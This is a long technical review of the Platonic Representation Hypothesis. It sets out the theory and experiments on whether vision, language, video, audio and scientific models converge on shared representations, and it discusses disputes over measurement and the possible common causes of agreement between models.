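In Shi and colleagues' experiments with this autoencoder, none of 48 pairs of runs without weight decay agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA within the chosen tolerance, at any sample size. With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples. For image classifiers with weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on distances and neighbours at the layer tested. Contrary to the prediction, all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbours without weight decay. The freedom that identifiability allows may therefore reduce neighbour overlap less in practice than the theory permits.

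This supports the simplicity argument, since a penalty on large weights produced agreement that the task alone could not. It also makes the inference from agreement to reality less direct, because the distances these runs share depend on both the data and a convention that an engineer chose.

### The mathematical case for a common endpoint

Huh and colleagues describe an idealised world, made up of a sequence of distinct events, to explain what networks might be converging on. A camera turns each event into one image, and a writer turns it into one sentence. Both mappings are one-to-one, so no two events share an image or a sentence.

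A contrastive learner receives two observations and has to judge whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. Let $P(a)$ be the probability of observing $a$, and $P(a,b)$ the probability of observing $a$ and $b$ close together. If a fraction $q$ of the pairs are genuine, the odds that a given pair is genuine are

$$\frac{q\,P(a,b)}{(1-q)\,P(a)P(b)}$$

The best possible score for the pair is the logarithm of these odds. It consists of a constant, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, plus the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

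$$\text{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

PMI is zero when two observations occur together exactly as often as chance would predict, and positive when they occur together more often. If the learner's score is the dot product of the two representations, an ideal learner therefore has

$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\text{PMI}(a,b)+c$$

The table of these dot products is the network's kernel. Because observation is one-to-one, two images occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching sentences. The PMI is the same in both modalities, so an ideal vision model and an ideal language model have the same kernel up to a constant. The constant cancels when we compute distances:

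$$\|f(a)-f(b)\|^2=\text{PMI}(a,a)+\text{PMI}(b,b)-2\,\text{PMI}(a,b)$$

The two models therefore agree on every distance, and those distances describe relations between events, not between images or sentences. All four claims are true in this world.

The derivation depends heavily on its assumptions. Dot products can't reproduce every table of numbers, so Huh and colleagues prove that suitable representations exist under a further condition. That condition requires, among other things, that no two different events occur together more often than chance, which would exclude most of what makes the world predictable. They call it somewhat strict and expect that a weaker one would do. The representations may also need as many dimensions as there are events. Huh and colleagues present the construction as one candidate for the endpoint and say that other assumptions could lead to different endpoints.

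### Two objectives, two geometries

One of those assumptions is the training objective. The hypothesis covers networks with different objectives, but Shi and colleagues prove that two contrastive objectives can lead to different distances even in an idealised world. The two are InfoNCE, a common objective in which the learner picks an input's true partner from a set of candidates, and the spectral contrastive loss.

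Both learn how much more often two inputs occur together than chance predicts, but on different scales. InfoNCE learns the logarithm of this ratio and the spectral loss learns the ratio itself. Pairs that occur together 1, 10 and 100 times as often as chance would get 0, 2.3 and 4.6 on one scale and 1, 10 and 100 on the other. After Shi and colleagues scale all representations to length 1, a squared distance $D$ under InfoNCE becomes

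$$2\big(1-e^{-D/(2t)}\big)$$

under the spectral loss, where $t$ is a setting called the temperature. At $t=0.5$, squared distances of 1 and 2 become about 1.26 and 1.73. The order is the same but the proportions are not. With enough data the two learners will have identical neighbours and spanning trees, while their CKA stays below 1.

Learners needed a great deal of data to agree exactly on the order of distances. None of 96 pairs ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order after 268 million examples, but 94 did after 17 billion. The prediction failed in trained image networks. With 500,000 images, all 64 pairs disagreed even on neighbours, and a single increasing function explained only 15 per cent of the mismatch left after a straight-line fit. Real networks trained with different objectives seem to differ in more complicated ways than the theorem describes.

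The theorem means that two learners can have the same statistical model of which events occur together but different kernels. Whether that counts as one endpoint or two depends on whether the hypothesis requires equal distances, as Huh and colleagues' derivation implies, or only the same ordering.

### When observation is not one-to-one

The assumption of one-to-one observation fails whenever language uses one word for several things. Take three kinds of event: seeing something navy, seeing something sky-blue, and seeing the sea. Suppose each has a probability of 0.1. The sea occurs together with navy with probability 0.03 and with sky-blue with probability 0.01. A network trained on images can tell all three apart, so its ideal kernel contains

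$$\text{PMI}(\text{navy},\text{sea})=\log\frac{0.03}{0.1\times0.1}=\log3,\qquad \text{PMI}(\text{sky-blue},\text{sea})=\log\frac{0.01}{0.1\times0.1}=0$$

Now suppose that captions call both colours "blue". The word has a probability of 0.2 and occurs together with the sea with probability 0.04, so

$$\text{PMI}(\text{blue},\text{sea})=\log\frac{0.04}{0.2\times0.1}=\log2$$

The image network learns to associate the sea with navy but not with sky-blue, while the caption network learns a single association of intermediate strength. Both are ideal learners, and each accurately captures its own data. More captions of the same kind would only make the estimate of log 2 more precise, but captions that distinguish the shades would make the kernels converge. This is consistent with Huh and colleagues' finding that vision and language models agree more when captions are more detailed.

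Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, derive agreement without the one-to-one assumption. They generate artificial sentences from a tree. The symbol at the top stands for the most abstract content, and each symbol expands into two more specific ones, down to a row of 16 symbols that serves as the sentence. Two languages share the rules for the upper levels but have different rules and symbols lower down. Every symbol can expand in several ways, so many sentences can express the same meaning, although each sentence has only one meaning.

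The best way to predict the next symbol in such a sentence is to work up from the symbols seen so far to the abstract content, then back down to the next symbol. If successive layers carry out these steps, representations of two languages should differ in the early layers, be most alike in the middle and differ again near the output. Doshi and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers, including pairs of models trained separately, each on one language. Similarity was higher when the languages shared more levels.

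Their theory also explains why agreement should stay incomplete. The middle layers still have to carry language-specific details, which the network needs to produce the next symbol. The theory also distinguishes shared neighbourhoods from shared coordinates, where two languages use the same directions for the same content. A classifier trained on one language's representations works directly on another's only if they share coordinates. In a single network trained on both languages, this happened only when enough training sentences mixed the two.

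The theory predicted that if one removes from each layer of a large language model whatever a linear map could predict from the layer before, the remainder is more similar across languages than the full representation. The researchers confirmed this in existing models. A confirmed new prediction supports the theory better than a fit to known facts. But the theory assumes the shared upper levels, so it shows how a common hidden structure would produce agreement without showing that photographs and sentences have one.

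### The colour study

Huh and colleagues used colour to test their account of what representations converge toward. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues had found that language models trained only on text arrange colour words much as human perception arranges colours, and that larger models match human perception more closely. Huh and colleagues repeated this work and asked whether learning from images leads to the same arrangement.

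For images, they sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from CIFAR-10 pictures. They sorted the colours into bins, so that the calculation had no information about which bins were similar, and computed the PMI of every pair. They then arranged the colours in three-dimensional space so that those with a high PMI were close together. For language, they took 20 colour words and placed each in three short sentences, such as "This color is" followed by the word. They measured the distances between the representations in two text models, one trained with a contrastive objective and the other to fill in missing words, and turned these distances into a three-dimensional arrangement in the same way.

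After rotating, shifting and scaling the results, they compared them with CIELAB, a standard colour space in which equal distances look about equally different to people. All three arrangements roughly matched it, with similar colours next to each other. The adjustments can't create such an order, so it must already have been present in the results.

This evidence is limited, however. The comparison is made by eye, and the image side uses a table of counts rather than a neural network. The study therefore shows that co-occurrence in images contains the structure that text models learn, not that a vision model and a text model converge on it. Colour is also a favourable case, because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same surface under slightly different light, so similar colours occur together for purely optical reasons. And with only 20 words, each standing for an average shade, the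 study can't detect the kind of loss in the navy and sky-blue example.

### Limits that Huh and colleagues concede

Huh and colleagues accept that some information belongs to one modality. For example, words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no image easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". To account for this, they suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge fully if their inputs are informative enough and the networks are large enough. Otherwise, they agree up to a ceiling that depends on how much information the inputs share and on each network's capacity. This version is more plausible than the original but harder to refute, because weak agreement could always mean that the ceiling is low. To test it, researchers would need to estimate the ceiling independently.

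"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also limits its claim to systems that have to do many things well. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common, and for a narrow job the most efficient solution can be a shortcut detached from reality. In 2024, the paper reported no comparable convergence in robotics, where data are expensive and slow to collect.

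Finally, "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" concedes that two habits among researchers could make networks resemble each other, and us, even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible. Many researchers try to build systems that reason and perform like people, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips.

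## Tests of convergence between vision and language models

Agreement between an image network and a language model is the hardest kind to explain by a shared set-up. Two image networks may agree because both respond to the same colours and textures, which captions don't have. If an image network places two photographs of lighthouses close together and a language model does the same with their captions, it is probably because both represent what the photographs show. Some shared causes remain, such as the people who produced both kinds of data and the transformer design of nearly all the networks in these tests. The test is also hard to pass because a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph.

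Merullo and colleagues had already stitched the two kinds of network together in 2022, using a single linear map to feed an image network's output into a language model. The language model could then caption images and answer questions about them. But a linear map can make up for differences in geometry, so this success doesn't show that the two networks had arranged their inputs in the same way.

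### The 2024 experiment

Huh and colleagues compared the geometry of the representations without fitting a map between them. They ran 1,024 images from WIT, a Wikipedia dataset, through vision transformers and the images' captions through language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Each vision transformer had learned in one of five ways: by classifying photographs, by filling in hidden parts of images (MAE), by another method that needs no labels (DINOv2), by matching images to captions (CLIP), or by matching captions first and then classifying photographs.

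For each image, they used the vector at the class token, a position in the network that gathers information about the whole picture. For each caption, they averaged the vectors of all the tokens, because the last token alone gave no strong signal. They then measured neighbour overlap with $k=10$, comparing each photograph's ten nearest photographs with its caption's ten nearest captions. They did this for every pair of layers and kept the highest score.

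The overlap rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted ordinary web text. Better vision networks also agreed more with language models. The highest score was 0.16, which means that each photograph had an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours per photograph. CLIP scored higher than comparable networks, and its score fell after further training on classification. This is unsurprising because CLIP learned from captions, so DINOv2 and MAE are cleaner tests.

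Language models whose representations were more similar to those of DINOv2, a vision model, also did better on the common-sense test HellaSwag and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. This fits the hypothesis, but larger models improve at many things at once, so the correlation doesn't show that a shared representation made them better.

The researchers also tested whether captions limit agreement by leaving out details of the image. They had a language model summarise very detailed image descriptions to various lengths, and found that agreement was higher for longer captions.

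### Does the trend survive correction for chance?

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 1,024 pairs, 12 language models and 17 vision transformers, which make 204 pairs of models. The networks had between 0.19 and 8 times as many dimensions as there were inputs, so the widest were well within the range where CKA is high by chance. For each measure, the researchers calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language models' ability, before and after calibrating the highest score across layers:

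| Measure | Correlation with ability, before | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (DINOv2 only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs agreed more than chance would explain, on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the dispute is about whether agreement grows. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods but not on a shared global geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. They say it "refines rather than refutes" the Platonic version, which implies the Aristotelian one.

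The evidence against global convergence is less clear than the evidence for local convergence. A correlation of 0.45 is much weaker than 0.86, but it is not zero. The result for debiased CKA is also puzzling, because its chance level is already zero for every pair of layers, so calibration should change it very little. Before calibration, it still had a correlation of 0.65 with ability, which suggests that width alone does not produce the whole trend.

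In October 2026, Shi and colleagues offered the explanation that calibrating the highest score across layers can subtract too much, as described earlier. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the trend in CKA with model size from an increase (0.68) to a decrease (−0.85). They could predict this drop from the features of each model on its own, without looking at how well any image matched its caption. LLaMA-1 has only four sizes, so its trend can swing widely, but the prediction is good evidence that calibration itself causes much of the change.

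Shi and colleagues also calibrated CKA at layers chosen in advance, halfway through the networks and at the end. With the original experiment's preprocessing, the trend with language-model size kept its direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question, which seems right, because whether the trend disappears depends on how one corrects for the search over layers.

### Larger sets of images

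Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) present the most serious challenge to the 2024 result in *Back into Plato's Cave*. They point out that the nearest neighbours among 1,024 images are often not very similar. If an image shows a car and the set contains only one other car, both networks may pick it because nothing else is closer. In a larger set, the networks might make different but equally reasonable choices, with the image network picking a car photographed from the same angle and the language model picking a caption that names the same make of car.

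To test this, they kept the original 1,024 images as the starting points but searched for neighbours among either a million image-caption pairs from Wikipedia or 15 million from LAION, a collection gathered from the web. They removed near-identical images and repeated captions. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, overlap at $k=10$ fell from 0.135 with the original set to 0.008 with 15 million pairs. At $k=1$ it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they instead kept $k$ at 1 per cent of the set's size, overlap stayed about the same.

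The decline also appeared within the Wikipedia data alone, so switching to web images did not cause it. It persisted when Koepke and colleagues reselected the best layers for each set size, used larger networks, or tried other image networks and language models. They also had Google's Gemini 3 Flash write new captions for the million Wikipedia images, averaging 478 words each. These raised the scores but didn't stop the decline.

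An overlap of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million pairs, so the representations are still related even at this fine scale. Koepke and colleagues reply that an overlap far above chance does not amount to convergence, because two identical representations would have the same neighbours in a set of any size.

Shi and colleagues argue that at least part of the fall comes from the size of the set, because comparing a fixed number of neighbours tests finer detail in a larger set. Suppose an image network arranges photographs along a line 1,000 units long, and a language model places each caption within one unit of the same position. With 100 photographs, neighbours are about 10 units apart, so these small shifts rarely change which is nearest. With 100,000 photographs, about 200 lie within one unit of any given photograph, so which is nearest depends largely on chance, even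 though the two networks are as similar as before. The nearest 1 per cent covers about 10 units in either set, and most of its members stay the same.

This explains how overlap can fall without any change in the networks, but the fall is still informative. Shi and colleagues conjecture that as the set grows at a fixed $k$, overlap approaches 1 if the two representations agree up to a local change of scale, some value between 0 and 1 if one is an otherwise smooth distortion of the other, and 0 if one network separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. They accept that the vision-language results are consistent with the last case.

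Comparisons within one modality support the same interpretation. As the Wikipedia set grew to a million, overlap at $k=1$ stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 for two sizes of OpenLLaMA and between 0.35 and 0.45 for two sizes of DINOv2. Networks from the same family are similar, so comparing DINOv2 with CLIP, which was trained differently, is a fairer control. Their overlap was lower but still far more stable than the overlap between images and text. Overlap at most halved across these same-modality pairs, while the vision-language score fell by a factor of about 50, so a larger set does not inevitably cause such a steep fall.

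These results change the interpretation of the 2024 experiment, because its test at the nearest 1 per cent was coarse. Koepke and colleagues make the same point about the Aristotelian hypothesis, whose "local" neighbourhoods are the same size. With a million pairs, better language models no longer tended to agree more with DINOv2 at $k=10$, but the trend returned at the nearest 1 per cent. Gröger and colleagues had found that the trend was also flatter at $k=100$, or about 10 per cent of their set. Better language models thus seem to gain most of their extra agreement at an intermediate scale, where networks must distinguish kinds of scene but not individual scenes of the same kind.

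### Several captions for one image

The original experiment paired each image with exactly one caption, although many captions can fit one image and many images can fit one caption. In WIT itself, before the researchers removed duplicates, about 7 per cent of captions belonged to more than one image, and about 25 per cent of images had more than one caption.

Koepke and colleagues tested the effect on a dataset with 12 artificial images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real photograph. Overlap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA at $k=10$ fell from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images for each prompt, and from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions for each photograph. They saw the same decline with up to five real captions or images from WIT.

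This decline is weak evidence about the networks because it would occur even if both represented every scene in the same way. Twelve images of the same scene fill one another's neighbour lists, while the single caption's neighbours must be captions of other scenes. CKA and RSA stayed nearly constant as the researchers added images or captions, as did a version of neighbour overlap that grouped images and captions by their source and allowed the number of neighbours to vary. Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the decline as a limitation of the measure, not as further evidence against convergence.

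### How much agreement is possible?

A cross-modal score is easier to interpret next to the score of two good networks of the same modality, which Koepke and colleagues call a ceiling. They compared the two using ImageNet photographs, each with Gemini captions of several lengths. They calibrated every score and searched for the best layers separately for each pair of models.

RSA scores for image networks were about 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Agreement between DINOv2 and the language models reached 51 to 58 per cent of the vision ceiling on RSA, but 83 to 92 per cent on CKA. CKA depends mainly on the few directions in which the inputs vary most, while RSA also reflects many smaller differences.

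The researchers showed this by rebuilding each representation from only its largest directions of variation and gradually adding the rest. For DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, RSA was highest, at 0.75, with three directions. Adding all the others reduced it to 0.55, while CKA fell by only 0.01. Two image networks, or two language models, still agreed well when the comparison included the smaller directions, so these directions contain more than noise, and their arrangement is consistent within each modality but differs between the two.

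On the original 1,024 Wikipedia images, replacing the captions with Gemini's descriptions and making these longer raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82. Most of the gain came by about 250 words. The short Wikipedia captions gave lower scores than any of Gemini's. Even the representations of two language models from different families were less similar on the Wikipedia captions, with an RSA of 0.75 compared with at least 0.92 on Gemini's. The scores in the 2024 experiment and in Gröger and colleagues' repetition are therefore lower than they would have been with better captions.

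This confirms the earlier finding about detailed captions, but the plateau suggests that missing information is not the only reason for the gap, since several hundred more words should otherwise have kept narrowing it. The two kinds of network may organise the world differently. The plateau could also arise because a language model's vector is an average over all the tokens, which may not preserve every detail of a long description.

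Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share coarse categories but organise the finer structure differently. They compare image networks and language models to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a species perceives it. Their evidence for a remaining gap is strong, but the gap does not always widen at a finer scale. When they compared only photographs of the same ImageNet category, cross-modal RSA reached 77 to 85 per cent of the vision ceiling, a larger share than for all photographs together. When they compared only the average positions of the categories, cross-modal RSA was 0.79, about 84 per cent of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of image networks. Relative to the ceiling, then, the modalities agree about as well within categories as between them. One possible reason is that image networks also agree less with each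 other about photographs of the same category, which would lower the ceiling there. Mehrer and colleagues found such a drop in agreement between networks trained from different random seeds.

The size of the gap also depends on the choice of image networks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are versions of one method, and Ciernik and colleagues found that accurate image networks with different training objectives can have quite low similarity. If the ceiling were the similarity between such networks, language models might look closer to DINOv2 than these percentages suggest.

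### Do newer language models continue the trend?

The hypothesis predicts that agreement should keep growing as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on the original 1,024 images with 55 language models, 19 of which Huh and colleagues had used. Most of the other 36 were newer. They fitted a straight line to the 19 models, predicting neighbour overlap with DINOv2 from a benchmark score, and checked how well it predicted overlap for the other 36.

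Their measure of fit, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 if the line does only as well as always guessing the second group's average, and negative if it does worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | $R^2$, original models | $R^2$, added models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
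| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

On the last four benchmarks, the added models scored higher than the models the line was originally based on, without a matching increase in overlap. The same happened when the researchers left out models with extra training for conversation or reasoning, so such training does not explain the levelling off. With calibrated RSA and CKA, the line did not hold on any of the six benchmarks.

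The result is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't conclusive. The trend partly continued on Wikitext, which is closest to the measure of ability in the 2024 experiment. A model can also get much better at mathematics without learning anything new about the contents of photographs, so its GSM8K score may no longer indicate how well it represents captions. But when Koepke and colleagues tested only newer models without the extra training, the partial trend on Wikitext and HellaSwag disappeared, and $R^2$ was slightly negative on both.

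The test also improved only the language models, whereas the hypothesis concerns vision and language models that improve together. All the image networks were versions of DINOv2, from small to giant. The newest language models in the set, such as Qwen3 and gpt-oss, date from 2025, so it is unknown whether the plateau extends to the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Shared neighbours and shared distances

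Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on short distances, using a version of CKA in which similarity fades quickly with distance. When similarity faded fastest, most pairs of models agreed no more than expected by chance. The researchers concluded that the networks agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

This test may have had little to detect. With this setting, the kernel gives two inputs at distance $d$ a similarity of $\exp(-d^2/0.02)$. Koepke and colleagues report that images in the original set have an average cosine of about 0.80 with their nearest neighbours in DINOv2. For vectors of length 1, as in the original experiment, that cosine gives a kernel similarity of about two in a billion. Even nearest neighbours therefore count as unrelated, so the kernel contains almost no information about which images are alike.

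*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* offers a better test of the same 204 pairs of models, first examining whether convergence is limited to small neighbourhoods. After calibration, neighbour overlap and spanning-tree overlap were both above chance for every pair and generally increased with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. The paper concludes that networks are converging on global as well as local relations.

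Shi and colleagues dispute the word "global". In the vision-language pairs they examined, about 88 per cent of the links that the two trees shared were nearest-neighbour links, which every spanning tree contains. The two scores are therefore similar largely because they count many of the same links. The remaining 12 per cent were still more than chance would produce, so the networks share some larger-scale structure, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this larger-scale similarity grows with model size.

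*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* then turns to distances, using the stricter versions of both measures. These leave the following shares of the original scores:

| Strictness setting $\tau$ | Neighbour overlap that remains | Spanning-tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lenient) | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 (strict) | 5.8% | 5.5% |

A stricter setting was bound to lower the scores, as the paper acknowledges. If every shared link between neighbours were mismatched by the same amount, the scores in the first two rows would correspond to a difference in length of roughly 10 to 17 per cent. At the strict setting, a link with a 10 per cent difference gets almost no weight. The distances between shared neighbours may therefore be fairly similar even though the strict scores are tiny.

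Similarity between networks also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, for both language models and vision networks. Larger networks are more alike in which inputs they place close together, but the evidence that they are more alike in the exact distances between inputs is much weaker. The pattern was the same with cosine similarity in place of distance, and with distances adjusted for the local shape of each network's cloud of points.

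### Video and audio

Results for video are similar to those for still images. Gröger and colleagues compared four sizes of VideoMAE, a network trained on video clips, with the same 12 language models on 1,024 clips and their descriptions. Calibrated CKA showed no trend with model size. Neighbour overlap rose with the size of the language model, but only for the two larger video networks. The smaller ones seem to capture too little of the clips' content for a better language model to make a difference.

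*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* found that all 143 of its video-text pairs shared more neighbours and more spanning-tree links than expected by chance. Under stricter tests of distance, agreement was again weaker and rose less with model size.

Koepke and colleagues extended their tests of set size to 100,000 videos and, separately, 100,000 sound recordings, using the language model Gemma 2. As each set grew, overlap fell when measured over a fixed number of neighbours but stayed stable when measured over the nearest 1 per cent, as it had for images. Better language models agreed slightly more with the video network but no more with the audio network. The audio captions were very short, which may have hidden a trend. These tests covered fewer models and smaller sets than the tests on images, so they are weaker evidence about whether agreement grows.

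### Where the dispute stands

The re-examinations record only an informal response from the original team. Koepke and colleagues thank Phillip Isola, one of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis, for discussing their disagreements openly, but don't report which points he accepted. The 2024 paper left open whether differences in information between images and text matter much in practice. Koepke and colleagues argue that these differences do matter, because agreement stays below the same-modality ceiling even with long captions.

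The studies disagree less about the measurements than about what should count as convergence:

| Study | What it measured | Granularity | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Neighbour overlap on 1,024 image-caption pairs | Nearest 1% | Overlap rises with language-model ability, up to 0.16 |
| Gröger and colleagues | CKA, neighbour overlap and other measures on the same pairs, with calibration | Whole geometry, and nearest 1% to 10% | The trend in CKA weakens greatly, while the trend in neighbour overlap remains |
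| Koepke and colleagues | Neighbour overlap in sets of up to 15 million pairs | From the nearest 1% down to a single neighbour | Overlap is stable at 1% but almost disappears at a fixed number of neighbours |
| Koepke and colleagues | RSA and CKA compared with same-modality ceilings | Whole geometry, and between and within categories | Agreement is substantial but stays below the ceiling, even with long captions |
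| *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* | Shared neighbours, spanning-tree links and their lengths | Nearest 1%, and links across the whole set | Shared relations increase with model size, exact distances much less |
| Shi and colleagues | The effects of calibration, set size and nearest-neighbour links on the other results | From nearest neighbours to the whole geometry | Method explains part of the conflict, and global convergence remains open |

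## What agreement between networks is evidence of

Even perfect agreement between two networks would leave open what they agree about. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, which is too generous given the disputes over measurement, but adds that researchers have no consensus on what the representations converge to. Getting from "networks agree" to "networks have found the structure of reality" takes an argument with at least three premises:

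1. Networks' representations agree more than chance would explain.
2. The best explanation is the world that their data describe, and not something else they share, such as training text or design.
3. Representations that agree for this reason are about the world and describe its structure correctly.

The first premise is secure for many pairs of networks. Experiments can test the second, while philosophers have mostly questioned the third.

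### Independent witnesses

Suppose two witnesses say that a shop was open on Sunday, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If they answer independently, they are 16 times as likely to both say "open" when the shop was open as when it was closed (0.64 against 0.04). If both are repeating the same newspaper, which is also right 80 per cent of the time, the ratio is only 4, and it stays at 4 however many other readers repeat the report.

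Large networks are somewhere between these cases. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concedes that complete independence of training data is unattainable at their scale. It counts networks as independently trained if they differ in design, objective and the way their developers selected the data, even if some sources overlap. Such networks can share several things besides the world:

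| Possible common cause | Experiment that would separate it from a common world |
|---|---|
| Overlapping data | Train networks on data about the same things from separate sources |
| Human authors | Use measurements that people neither perceive nor describe |
| Design and training method | Vary these while keeping the data fixed, and include untrained networks |
| Selection by researchers | Choose the designs in advance and report every result |

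### Overlapping data

Li and colleagues showed in experiments with small networks that sharing training data increases agreement. They point out that GPT, Jamba, Llama, PaLM and Phi all learned from parts of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. They also estimated the mutual information between the degree of overlap and two networks' CKA score, which was 0.360 for shared examples, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. The comparison is rough because the task experiment used different images.

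Even the networks that shared no training examples were trained on two halves of the same dataset. The experiment therefore shows that shared examples account for some of the agreement, but it doesn't show whether the rest comes from the world or from how the dataset was put together.

*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) cites a finding that networks trained on completely unrelated data don't agree at all. Both explanations predict this, since unrelated data need not describe the same part of the world. A better test would compare networks trained on data that come from separate sources but describe the same things. The Goldfish models, each trained on a single language, come close to this test, although their texts may still cover similar topics.

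### Text written by people who see

An image network and a language model share few training examples, but people who can see wrote most of the language model's training text. The language model could therefore learn from that text how the visual world is arranged.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) provides some evidence for this. The paper describes a text network with only 33 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany 50 million web images. On Huh and colleagues' test, the network's neighbour overlap with vision was 0.125, level with Qwen2.5 language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters. Text about pictures may be unusually useful for matching vision, but the small network's different training objective may also explain part of the result.

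*Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) changed the text given to a language model without changing the model itself. Prompting the model to "see" what a caption described could increase its overlap with a vision network. For one photograph of a meal, the prompt led the model to write about fried rice, omelette and sauce instead of geography and culture, and the nearest neighbours became other dishes. The increase depended on correct sensory language, which the researchers tested by having the text rewritten without words for sights, sounds, smells, tastes and textures.

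Agreement also depends on what the photographs show. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that agreement fell when only the objects in each photograph remained, and fell further when only the background remained.

The world could still be a cause of the agreement, since people's descriptions of a street depend partly on what is in it. But human perception and interests filter that information before it reaches a network. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that this is also true of photographs. Ordinary cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, usually from human eye level, and compression discards details that people rarely notice.

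### Design, training and selection

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* found almost no similarity between untrained networks, so by its measure architecture alone does not produce agreement. Architecture can still influence what training produces. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three models that read text only from left to right had higher CKA with one another than with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. Architecture predicted CKA better than developer or data source. But the comparison covered only four models, and neighbour overlap did not separate the three left-to-right models from FLAN-T5.

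Ramidi and Scharp raise a related worry that contrastive training could give unrelated networks similarly shaped spaces, because it pulls matching examples together and spreads the rest over a sphere, whether the data are text, images or sound. However, the similarity score falls sharply when the pairs are shuffled. This counts against the explanation, because similarity due to a common shape alone would survive shuffling.

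Selection is harder to rule out, because researchers can compare only the networks that people chose to build and publish. A fair test would train a random sample of designs, including some that run badly on current chips, and compare every network that learned the task.

### Models of matter

Scientific models let researchers look for agreement between networks without relying on human descriptions of everyday life. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take molecules as input in the form of character strings that list atoms and bonds, some take the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and others take protein sequences or structures. The comparison also included general language models.

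For small molecules, models that read strings and models that read atomic positions agreed more than the best pairs of vision and language models, as measured by a version of CKA restricted to nearest neighbours. Protein models that read sequences and those that read structures agreed nearly twice as well as the best of these small-molecule pairs. Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium.

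The models are less independent than the variety of their inputs suggests. The small molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a list of bonds contained most of the relevant information about the atoms' positions. The materials models learned energies calculated with density functional theory, an approximation to quantum mechanics, so any systematic error in that method would affect all of them. UMA's training data also included the materials collection used for the test. Other models trained on that collection could be both more accurate and more like UMA for that reason alone. However, similarity also rose with size and accuracy within single families of models, which is harder to explain this way.

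On familiar materials, training data strongly affected how similar the models' representations were. An eSEN model and an EquiformerV2 model trained on the same dataset were more alike, despite their different architectures, than two eSEN models trained on different datasets. On large molecules unlike anything in most of the models' training data, the pattern reversed and models grouped by architecture. Nearly all of them performed badly on these molecules, yet their representations contained almost the same limited information. Networks can evidently agree because they lack the same information, so agreement is evidence of accuracy only when accuracy is also tested separately.

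Edamadaka and colleagues treat similarity to other good models as a sign that a model generalises. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but was unlike the other accurate models, and they concluded that it had learned a solution too specific to those molecules. This reasoning would be circular on its own, because it assumes that agreement between models shows whether they are right. The conclusion is more convincing because they also cite a broader chemical benchmark on which a rival model did much better.

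### Models of galaxies

In astronomy, a network's representations can be checked against physical quantities that are known independently. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) gave galaxy images to networks that had mostly learned from everyday pictures. The researchers tested how well a linear map could recover three quantities from each network's representations: redshift (which indicates distance), the mass of the stars, and the rate of star formation relative to that mass. Larger networks generally allowed more accurate recovery.

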